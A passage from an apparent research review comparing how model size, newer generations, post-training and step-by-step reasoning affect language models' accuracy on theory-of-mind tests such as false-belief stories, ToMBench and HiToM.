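Trott and colleagues then used a regression to predict each model's accuracy from its parameter count, the amount of text in its training data and whether it was instruction-tuned. Together, the three factors accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy. Only parameter count had a statistically significant effect. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of 2 points.

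That figure doesn't isolate the effect of size, because it mixes comparisons within a model family with comparisons between families, which may differ in many other ways. The regression had no term for family, and the main sample contains only one size of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3.

Larger models also did not always score higher. The best model was OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which outscored the 32-billion-parameter version. In an appendix, Trott and colleagues tested seven more models: Qwen2.5-72B, two versions of Mixtral, and four Llama models with 70 billion parameters. They scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. The best of them, an instruction-tuned Llama 3, got two fewer passages right than OLMo 2 13B despite having more than five times as many parameters. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, though, compared with a third of the models in the main sample.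 Large models seem to respond fairly reliably to what the character saw, but often not strongly enough to reach the right answer.

The log odds of larger models also more closely tracked how people's answers varied from passage to passage, although the best model accounted for only 26% of that variation.

Trott and colleagues left out proprietary models and expect that the most advanced ones might do better. The 74.5% result comes from mostly small and mid-sized open-weight models, so it doesn't establish a limit for current systems.

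### Opposite trends in the two kinds of story

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on the same 192 passages. They analysed the false-belief stories and their controls separately. Larger models did much better on the false-belief stories but worse on the controls. Averaging the two scores can hide opposite trends like these.

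The researchers give detailed figures for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Each figure in the first four rows covers 48 passages. The last three rows are averages of those four rows.

| Passages | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, ending with "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| False belief, ending with an action | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
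| True belief, ending with "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| True belief, ending with an action | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| All false-belief stories | 27% | 30% | 74% | 91% |
| All true-belief controls | 76% | 84% | 54% | 55% |
| All 192 passages | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

A model can get some of these high scores without understanding what the character saw. When the passage ended with an action, the 7-billion-parameter model got every control story right but only 2 of the 48 false-belief stories, because it named the object's current location almost every time. When the passage ended with "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named the original location in most of both the control and false-belief stories.

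A test made only of false-belief stories would therefore exaggerate the benefit of size. It would show a gain of about 64 points from the smallest to the largest OLMo 2 model, compared with 21 points when the controls are included. If the test also used only the "thinks" wording, scores would rise from 29% for the smallest model to 98% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The task would look solved, although the largest model fails about two-thirds of the matching controls.

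Asking where the object really is, as ToMBench does, doesn't fix this problem. A model could name the original location whenever a question contains "thinks" and the current location whenever it doesn't. It would then answer both questions about a false-belief story correctly without considering who saw the move, and only the control would reveal this.

The table also contains evidence that size does improve performance. With the action endings, the average over stories and controls rises from 51% at 1 billion parameters to 79% at 32 billion, and the largest model does well on both kinds of story. With "thinks", the average rises only from 52% to 67%.

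OLMo 2 13B scored 74.5% in the study by Trott and colleagues but 64% on the same passages in the study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. Trott and colleagues tested the released model, which had received further training after the checkpoint used in the other study, and the two teams calculated the probabilities of the location words differently. The finding that the 13B model was best may depend on such details, because the 32B model scored higher than it did in the Kouwenhoven study. In both studies, larger models scored higher on average.

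### Why the verb "thinks" matters

Linguists call "think" a non-factive verb because a speaker who says "Priya thinks the shop is open" isn't committed to the shop being open. A speaker who is sure that it's open would normally say "Priya knows the shop is open", so "thinks" suggests that Priya may be wrong.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this hint from text, where "thinks" often marks a difference between what someone believes and what is true. A model would then tend to follow "thinks" with the location that does not match reality, which is correct in a false-belief story but wrong in a control.

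Trott and colleagues found that both models and people chose the original location more often after "thinks" than after an action. The effect in people was stronger than in 49% of the models. What the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models. Trott and colleagues infer that exposure to language alone could explain the verb's effect on people, but that people's understanding of what others know probably depends on something more. Adults in the 2023 study also found the controls slightly harder than the false-belief stories, though the difference was far smaller than in the models.

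Trott and colleagues found that the verb's effect grew with model size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that it was about equally strong at every size, but they measured its effect on accuracy, not on which location the model chose. In their OLMo 2 figures, the verb makes almost no difference to the smallest model and a large difference to the other three. A stronger response to "thinks" would explain why the larger models do worse on the controls.

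### The steering experiment

To test whether the wording causes these answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues intervened inside the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B. They chose this model because the two endings affected it so differently.

They began with pairs of passages that were identical except that one had a "thinks" ending and the other an action ending. As a model reads a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each passage and subtracted those for the action ending from those for the "thinks" ending. This gave a "think vector", a direction in the model's internal representation that separates the two wordings. They then added this vector to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model read another passage, and checked how the answers changed. For each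 scenario, they built the vector from the other 11 so that it could not contain information about the story being tested.

If the account is right, adding the vector should push the model towards the original location and subtracting it should push the model away. The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12, with these effects on accuracy:

| Passages | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
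| False belief, ending with an action | Rose | Fell |
| False belief, ending with "thinks" | Fell | Fell |
| True belief, ending with an action | Fell | Rose |
| True belief, ending with "thinks" | Little change | Rose |

Only one result clearly goes against the prediction. Adding the vector to false-belief stories that already ended with "thinks" lowered accuracy. The model already had a nearly perfect score on those stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the redundant signal disrupted the model.

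The experiment shows that something in the contrast between the two endings causes the model's answers to change. The verb itself may not be responsible, because one ending describes a belief and the other an action, and the vector captures that whole difference. The researchers recommend repeating the tests with other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". They steered only a 7-billion-parameter model, so the experiment does not directly show that the same signal causes the poor control scores of the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models.

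*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studied other models and found evidence of a mechanism that is not specific to beliefs. In Qwen2.5-14B, a group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for outdated photographs, which don't involve anyone's mind. A verb that hints at such a difference might engage this mechanism even when the belief is true, but Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional processing specific to beliefs.

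Larger models may do more than respond to a verb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which researchers looked for representations of characters' beliefs in the internal activations of models from several families. These representations became more reliable as models grew, so a larger model may contain better information about what a character believes and still give the wrong answer because of the wording. Kouwenhoven and colleagues similarly argue that the verb can interfere with a model's reasoning about beliefs even if the model is capable of it, but that only a model that succeeds with both wordings and both kinds of story should get credit for such reasoning.

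### Beliefs about beliefs

Claims that larger models do better on more deeply nested beliefs are older but rest on weaker comparisons. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote a new set of questions and compared five models with adults in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. The questions went up to the sixth order, as in "Ana hopes that Ben believes that Carla wants Dan to know that Eve thinks that Femi feels guilty".

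OpenAI's GPT-4 reached the adult level overall, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. On sixth-order questions, GPT-4 did better than the adults. Street and colleagues concluded that size and fine-tuning, the further training that follows pre-training, work together to produce these abilities. They tested only five models, and GPT-4's size was undisclosed, so they could suggest this explanation but not measure how much size contributed.

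Very small models can handle some nested beliefs if their training prepares them for it. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) varied the size of a specially trained model from 80 million to just over 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on second- and third-order questions rose with size and then levelled off above 80%. The smallest model did not score significantly lower than the 370-million-parameter baseline. Many general-purpose models that struggle with nested beliefs are far larger than these, so a lack of parameters probably doesn't fully explain their failures.

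### Size and the other kinds of mental state

The controlled evidence on size is about characters' beliefs, mostly simple ones about where an object is. The two studies of the 192 passages do not show whether larger models are better at recognising hidden emotions or understanding sarcasm.

CogToM covers those abilities, and Tong and colleagues plot every model's accuracy on each task in an appendix. But this chart has no printed values either, and they discuss size only in relation to the overall averages, so they give no measured effect of size for emotions, desires or any other category. The effect almost certainly differs between categories, because most models already score between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal communication, which leaves little room for a larger model to score higher. Scores on beliefs and knowledge vary much more.

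ToMBench gives figures by category for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The table shows how many points higher or lower Mixtral scored than the smaller model in each category, based on the results Chen, Wu and colleagues published.

| Category | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | +7.6 | −1.5 |
| Desires | +5.4 | +1.4 |
| Intentions | +14.8 | +11.9 |
| Knowledge | −2.0 | −14.9 |
| Beliefs | +9.7 | −0.6 |
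| Non-literal communication | +4.4 | +0.7 |

Intentions are the only category with a large gain in both languages, and most of that gain comes from 20 questions about predicting what someone will do next. In English, Mixtral got 17 of these right and Mistral-7B got 8. The large loss on knowledge in English also comes mainly from the 40 questions about what people can see or hear. These differences depend on few questions and a single pair of models with different architectures, so they can't establish that size improves accuracy on intentions or reduces it on knowledge. The values behind CogToM's chart would be better evidence, because its Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 pairs answered at least 85 questions for every ability.

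## Do newer generations score higher at the same size?

Newer generations usually score higher at the same size. On broad test batteries, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 beat models from 2023 with two to six times as many parameters. The gains are less consistent on false-belief stories, where some newer versions score lower than the ones they replaced. More training text explains part of the improvement, but practice on test-like questions can raise scores by a similar amount.

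### The rise since 2023

Accuracy on CogToM rose from 45–55% for the Llama 2 models of July 2023 to above 80% for the best models of late 2025. This rise mixes the effects of generation and size, because many models also grew over those years.

Tong and colleagues tested two series of models that hold size nearly constant: Qwen-7B, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They give no figures for how much each generation added, but they report that Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama 2 13B and the much larger Mixtral-8x7B. Llama 2 13B beat Llama 2 7B, so Qwen2.5-7B also outscored Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size released 14 months earlier.

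ToMBench scores allow a comparison between generations for only one family, Qwen. Qwen-14B averaged 56% in the original 2024 study. Qwen3-14B, from 2025, scored 76.1% in *ZenGen* (2026), a technical report that introduces a test of social reasoning and a set of models trained for it. The 20-point gap also reflects a difference in method, because only the newer model reasoned before answering. In tests by Gong and colleagues, however, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's ToMBench score by only about 5.5 points. Even without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 67.4%, 11 points above the older and larger Qwen-14B.

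*ZenGen* also compares Qwen3-32B with the newer, slightly smaller Qwen3.6-27B, both with reasoning, on EmoBench and SoMBench. EmoBench tests the understanding of emotions. SoMBench, the paper's own test, covers social interaction and norms as well as mental states.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 74.3% | 77.1% | 2.8 |
| ToMBench | 78.3% | 81.6% | 3.3 |
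| FANToM | 82.9% | 86.3% | 3.4 |
| EmoBench | 63.5% | 69.8% | 6.3 |
| SoMBench | 52.7% | 62.6% | 9.9 |

The newer model scores higher on all five tests, though its lead on HiToM's 1,200 questions could be due to chance. The FANToM scores are per question, so they are much higher than scores under the strict measure.

Google's Gemma family shows a similar improvement in a word-matching game. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two players each had a profession and tried to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. The best choice depended on what each player knew about the other. For example, if only the first player knew both professions, that player should choose the word linked to the second player's profession, because the second player could not guess the first's. Of the 14 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently reasoned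 from what the players knew and used that reasoning to make the right choices. Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation, did not. Each model played only 90 games, based on 10 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning, which may have helped its own result but is less likely to explain the difference between the two Gemma generations.

### Where newer models did not improve

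*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compared successive versions of Llama, Mistral and Microsoft's Phi. Scores on true-belief tasks rose in all three families. Mistral improved on two types of false-belief task, Llama declined on both, and Phi declined on one. Every model's average false-belief score was below 0.6. Better reading comprehension may explain the true-belief gains, but it was evidently not enough to improve false-belief performance.

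A larger anomaly appears in *Jev-ToM* (2026), which groups questions from several sources by the ability they test. GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, from November 2023, beat the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna in four of six categories, including beliefs (66.9% against 63.5%) and knowledge (76.1% against 72.6%). It also led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by more than 11 points on beliefs. These results are hard to reconcile with ToMBench, where GPT-3.5 averaged 58% in 2024 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82.8% in 2026. This may be because newer models lose more accuracy when they have to answer without reasoning first, but only a direct comparison under identical conditions could confirm this.

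Lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because newer models have improved on another test without reasoning. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), older models generally did poorly at tracking what others know, while the most recent ones matched or exceeded people. On the part that tested whether models could track their own knowledge, no model did notably better than chance without reasoning, and newer models did no better than older ones, although people did about equally well on both parts.

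### When belief tracking appears in training

Comparing finished models can't show which change between generations raised a score. Some developers also publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can watch a model of fixed size improve.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, did this for OLMo 2 and the older Pythia family, using the 192 false-belief and true-belief passages described in the previous section. Pythia's developers trained each model on about 299 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. OLMo 2 7B had processed 3.9 trillion tokens by the end of its main pre-training stage, and the 13B model had processed 5 trillion.

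The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size, including 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 7B and 13B rose above chance, but only towards the end of that training stage. OLMo 2 1B was trained on about as much text as the 7B model but did not improve in the same way. In the regression, parameters and tokens had a positive interaction (β = 0.07, standard error 0.008), meaning that extra text helped larger models more.

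Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared this late progress with grammar learning. OLMo 2 7B exceeded 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the belief passages, and its accuracy on the false-belief half later declined.

The late improvement in OLMo 2 13B was also uneven. Rivière and colleagues found that near the end of pre-training, its accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief stories ending with an action while falling on true-belief controls ending with "thinks".

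They also checked whether the model had first learned the basic facts of the stories. In the story about David's wine, OLMo 2 13B learned to report where the wine was at the start and end before it became good at predicting David's belief, as one would expect if belief tracking builds on an understanding of events. But when asked who had put the wine in the garage, the model tended to name Marta, not David. When the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, even though she had just moved the wine to the fridge. Its belief scores therefore did not reflect a consistent understanding of who had done and seen what.

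### What post-training changes

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation), and sometimes on tasks whose answers a program can check. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of models from the same families. In their regression, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high for instruction-tuned versions as for base versions, and 2.1 times as high for reasoning versions.

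The benefit depended on the type of passage:

| Version | Main effect (log odds) | Further change, false belief with an action ending | Further change, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | +0.33 | +0.37 | not reported |
| Reasoning | +0.74 | −1.09 | −0.93 |

Instruction tuning helped more on false-belief stories that end with an action, which a model cannot pass by reacting to the word "thinks". For reasoning versions, the two negative adjustments are larger than the main gain, so the improvement was mostly limited to false-belief stories that end with "thinks". The reasoning versions came only from OLMo 3 and Qwen3, and the intervals around these estimates are wide. The researchers also measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning before answering.

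Two studies of OLMo 2 show that post-training can improve accuracy on the hardest false-belief stories. Rivière and colleagues found that it markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on false-belief stories with action endings. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that fine-tuning and preference training helped the smaller models most on false beliefs. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, post-training clearly lowered accuracy on the true-belief controls. Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of instruction tuning across their 41 models, so its average benefit is probably modest.

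### Better training or practice on the tests?

The checkpoint studies provide good evidence that the amount of training text matters, because they compare a model with earlier versions of itself. They provide weaker evidence about the effect of text quality. OLMo 2's developers used different text from Pythia's as well as more of it, and neither study compared same-sized models trained on equal amounts of better and worse text. The studies also don't cover emotions or sarcasm.

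A model that follows instructions better could score higher on a battery without understanding minds any better. CogToM requires models to answer with only a letter inside double square brackets, and an older model might choose correctly but break the format. The studies of the 192 passages avoid this problem because they compare the probabilities of two words. Instruction tuning helped there too, so it does more than improve formatting. We don't know how much formatting contributed to the rise on CogToM, but researchers could find out by scoring Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on the probabilities they assign to the four options.

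Exposure to published tests is the hardest explanation to rule out. Newer models may have read many more stories like those in the tests, along with discussions of how to solve them. Memorised answers can't explain the CogToM results, because most of the questions did not exist until GPT-5.1 drafted them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found none of the 192 passages in OLMo 2's training data.

The *ZenGen* models show how much such practice can raise scores. Their developers trained Qwen models on newly generated questions in the style of existing benchmarks, without reusing the benchmarks' own items. This training, which also included written-out reasoning, raised Qwen3-8B's average over the five tests from 64.9% to 72.6%. The 7.8-point gain is larger than the 5.1-point gap between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B, and it put Qwen3-8B ahead of the original Qwen3-32B (70.3%).

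Gains from practice did not always carry over to other tests. After the first of the two training stages, the 8-billion-parameter model had gained 12.8 points on HiToM but lost 1.9 on SoMBench. The three larger models gained on both, by 4 to 8 points on HiToM and 0.6 to 4.4 on SoMBench. Including similar practice in ordinary training could therefore produce much of a generation's improvement on familiar tests, but its effect on unfamiliar tests is less certain.

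Training on familiar tests alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement from Qwen3 to Qwen3.6, because the newer model gained most on SoMBench, which its developers could not have known from earlier publications. This comparison is also imperfect, since SoMBench's makers chose many questions because existing models had failed them. That would lower the scores of whichever models they used for the selection.

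There is also some evidence against pure memorisation of false-belief stories. Sahin and colleagues found that the mechanism Qwen2.5-14B uses for these stories also operates in structurally similar tasks that contain no natural language, which memorising the stories would not explain. But they studied mainly the Qwen2.5 generation, so the finding doesn't show what changed between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

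### Scores of models released in 2026

The July 2026 *ZenGen* report has the widest set of overall scores for that year's models. It gives two sets of SoMBench results, one from a ranking of 20 models and one from the comparison across five tests.

| Model | SoMBench, 20-model ranking | SoMBench, five-test comparison | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | – | – |
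| GPT-5.5 | 69.1% | 68.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.5% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 63.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 62.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | 59.9% | 82.8% |

Scores are comparable only within a column, since Qwen3-8B scored 42.7% in the ranking and 49.2% in the five-test comparison. In the ranking, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 7.3 points. GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4, and their 0.3-point difference is well within the sampling error. Neither comparison isolates the effect of generation, because the models' sizes are unknown.

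On ToMBench, GPT-5.5 came within about 2 points of the human baseline. The four 2026 models with ToMBench scores are only 3 points apart, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them well.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) gave four newer models a narrower test in September 2026, with 1,800 questions about higher-order theory of mind. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.6%. With another prompting method, HOPTRACE, all four scored between 70% and 73%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's deficit disappeared. Much of the gap between these models therefore depended on the prompting method.

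Searches found no overall score on a broad set of theory-of-mind tests for GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, and no theory-of-mind results at all for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, though some may exist.

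## Does step-by-step reasoning raise accuracy?

Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy on some theory-of-mind tests and lowers it on others. It helps most reliably with simple questions about what one character believes, while results for deeply nested beliefs conflict. Some of the worst results for reasoning models come from a study with an output limit that may have cut off their answers.

### Chain-of-thought prompting in ToMBench

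In 2024, asking models to reason step by step barely changed their average scores on ToMBench. The table gives the mean accuracy of the ten models that Chen, Wu and colleagues tested.

| Category | Chinese, direct | Chinese, step by step | English, direct | English, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 60.7% | 59.9% | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| Desires | 55.2% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 50.0% |
| Intentions | 59.9% | 60.5% | 58.7% | 59.0% |
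| Knowledge | 34.4% | 40.7% | 34.0% | 40.8% |
| Beliefs | 60.8% | 59.2% | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| Non-literal communication | 60.8% | 60.3% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Mean | 55.3% | 55.7% | 54.4% | 54.6% |

The researchers concluded that the prompt almost never helps. They suggested that breaking a problem into steps is of little use to a model that lacks the underlying ability. But the prompt did raise accuracy on knowledge by more than 6 points. The overall mean rose much less because each category makes up only a sixth of it. The knowledge gain added about 1 point to the mean, and small losses in other categories canceled most of that.

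The knowledge score is itself an average of four abilities. The next table breaks down the English results.

| Knowledge ability | Questions | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone can imitate in pretend play | 30 | 14% | 24% |
| What someone can know from seeing or hearing | 40 | 57% | 67% |
| What someone can infer from partial information | 200 | 35% | 33% |
| What will attract someone's attention | 20 | 30% | 39% |

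The gain comes entirely from the three abilities with few questions. Accuracy fell slightly on the fourth, which has 200. Because the category score weights the four abilities equally, it rose by almost 7 points, but the share of all 290 questions that models answered correctly rose by less than 2 points. On pretend play, accuracy with reasoning is 24%, still no better than guessing among four options. Reasoning there seems mainly to have made the models less consistently wrong.

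The mean also hides opposite effects on individual models. In English, GPT-4-0613 gained 4.0 points overall from the prompt, and Mixtral-8x7B lost 4.8.

### Nine models compared on three tests

Reasoning models have been trained far more on reasoning than the models of 2024 were, so they might benefit more from step-by-step reasoning. Gong and colleagues tested this by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on ToMBench, ToMATO and HiToM.

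ToMATO questions ask what one speaker in a conversation thinks or feels, or what that speaker believes about the other's thoughts and feelings. In a typical HiToM story, five people enter a room, some of them move an object, and they leave one by one. The simplest questions (order zero) ask where the object really is. One published example has 15 answer options.

In each cell below, the first score is for the non-reasoning version and the second is for the reasoning version.

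| Test | GPT-4o / o4-mini | GPT-4o / o3 | DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | Qwen3-8B, off / on | Qwen3-32B, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 79.7% / 80.3% | 79.7% / 81.8% | 76.3% / 80.1% | 67.4% / 72.9% | 75.4% / 77.5% |
| ToMATO | 82.2% / 79.2% | 82.2% / 81.7% | 78.2% / 74.9% | 70.5% / 64.8% | 73.2% / 71.4% |
| HiToM | 60.7% / 54.7% | 60.7% / 74.7% | 69.4% / 54.9% | 55.8% / 48.1% | 58.6% / 68.0% |

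In all five pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning model scored higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO. On HiToM, o3 and Qwen3-32B scored higher than their non-reasoning counterparts, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B scored lower than theirs. Some of these differences are tiny. For example, o4-mini's lead on ToMBench was about 17 questions out of 2,860.

The two Qwen3 pairs are the fairest comparisons, because each uses one model with its reasoning mode switched off and on. The other pairs are separately trained models that differ in more than reasoning. Even the Qwen3 pairs gave opposite results on HiToM, where reasoning lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and raised the larger model's by 9.

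On ToMBench, reasoning versions did better on beliefs and emotions in every pair. The figures below are differences in percentage points.

| Category | o4-mini vs GPT-4o | o3 vs GPT-4o | R1 vs V3 | Qwen3-8B, on vs off | Qwen3-32B, on vs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | +0.7 | +1.4 | +9.0 | +17.7 | +2.6 |
| Emotions | +0.7 | +2.4 | +2.6 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Desires | +1.7 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.7 | −3.9 |
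| Intentions | −2.3 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Knowledge | +2.4 | −0.7 | +11.4 | −7.6 | +7.2 |
| Non-literal communication | −1.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

This differs from the 2024 pattern, in which beliefs and emotions fell slightly and knowledge rose. Knowledge now shows large changes in both directions.

### Simple and nested beliefs

The HiToM results depend heavily on how deeply the beliefs are nested.

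| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.6% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 85.0% | 67.9% | 42.1% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 97.1% | 62.9% | 54.6% | 37.9% | 40.4% |
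| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 100.0% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% |

On first-order questions, the reasoning version scored higher in all five pairs, by 1 to 22 points. On second-order and higher-order questions, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Qwen3-8B scored lower than their non-reasoning counterparts. Similarly, on ToMATO, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with reasoning on rose from 83.0% to 83.9% for first-order desires but fell from 70.3% to 57.0% for second-order desires.

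DeepSeek-V3's scores are suspicious for a different reason. They hardly change from second to fourth order, although the questions should get much harder. *Beyond Belief Nesting* offers a possible explanation. It found that only three of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions need a separate event in the story to settle each of the four beliefs. For 85% of the 120, the correct answer matches either the answer to a simpler question or the object's real final location. A model can therefore often answer correctly while ignoring some of the nesting, and a model that tries to work through every layer has more chances to make a mistake. Part of V3's 41-point lead over R1 may come from such shortcuts.

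The same researchers wrote questions that do need a separate event for each belief. On these, four models from 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 40.7% when they answered directly and 55.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the direct answers covered stories and dialogues while the chain-of-thought answers covered only stories. But the difference suggests that reasoning can help with nested beliefs when shortcuts are less useful.

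### Three explanations for the failures

Gong and colleagues give three explanations for the weak results of reasoning models. The first is that the models reason for too long. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were most often around 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, and its correct answers tended to be much shorter. This doesn't prove that length causes errors, since hard questions could produce both long answers and wrong ones. The researchers therefore raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, and its HiToM accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference.

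Even at the highest setting, o3 beat GPT-4o by almost 9 points, so the experiment is evidence against long reasoning, not against reasoning altogether.

The researchers also suggest that models need a moderate amount of reasoning, suited to the question. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, it scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% with its usual reasoning and 55.8% with none. Chain-of-thought prompting, which produces shorter reasoning, also helped the non-reasoning models on this test. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%.

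The best amount of reasoning also varied from question to question. On the 240 fourth-order HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning on and 39 only with it off. Always choosing the better mode for each question would have scored 61%, compared with 45% for leaving reasoning on throughout. Some of the correct answers given in only one mode were probably lucky guesses, so the realistic gain is smaller.

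Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider an answer, so the researchers tried ending the reasoning once the word had come up too often. On HiToM, this raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs from 57.1% to 70.1%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 55.7%, which only brought it back to its score without reasoning. On ToMBench, stopping early made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

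The last explanation is answer matching, in which a model looks for reasons to pick one of the listed options instead of working out the answer from the story. To test this, the researchers removed the options from HiToM and asked the models for the location directly.

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1% | 62.9% |
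| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.7% | 51.0% |

Both reasoning models improved by about 14 points when the answer options were removed, even though guessing is harder without them. Their written reasoning also followed the story in order, instead of jumping between the options to look for evidence for each.

The researchers then had models reason before showing them the answer options. This helped on HiToM but not on ToMBench or ToMATO, where questions are more open-ended and a model may reach a sensible conclusion that isn't among the options. One ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. The expected answer is that she is suggesting they make new friends together, but the model's answer was that she wanted to go to the park.

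### Could the output limit have caused the errors?

Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. English text averages four or five characters per token, so the limit is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. R1's wrong answers on HiToM also peak in this range. A model cut off before it named an option would get no credit, however good its reasoning was.

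Truncation would also explain much of the other evidence. Higher effort would push more of o3's answers past the limit, if the limit applied to its hidden reasoning. Forcing Qwen3-8B to answer after 1,500 tokens would let it complete answers that it otherwise never finished. Removing 15 options would shorten the reasoning by leaving less to discuss. Truncation would lower accuracy more on HiToM than on ToMBench because HiToM's hardest questions produce the longest answers.

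Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) set much higher token limits, up to 10,000 for reasoning models, in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*. They note that verbose models such as R1 can fail to produce a valid answer when the limit is very low. *ZenGen* reported 74.3% on HiToM for Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which is 6 points higher than the result from Gong and colleagues, but its ToMBench score was less than 1 point higher than theirs. Truncation would produce that pattern, though differences in prompts could too.

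The token limit is less likely to explain the losses on ToMATO, where R1's errors were less concentrated among long answers and o3's accuracy barely changed with reasoning effort. The small but consistent losses on ToMATO are therefore better evidence than the large losses on HiToM that reasoning can reduce accuracy. Rerunning HiToM with a 10,000-token limit would show how many of its errors were unfinished answers.

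### Altered stories

Reasoning looks more useful on stories meant to mislead a model that has learned the standard version. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new questions that each change a small but decisive detail of a familiar story, following the principles of an earlier study of GPT-3. They tested four reasoning models, as well as Anthropic's Claude with its thinking switched off. Each answer earned one point, half a point or nothing, depending partly on the explanation.

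| Model | Points out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 10 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 |
| Claude, thinking off | 7 |

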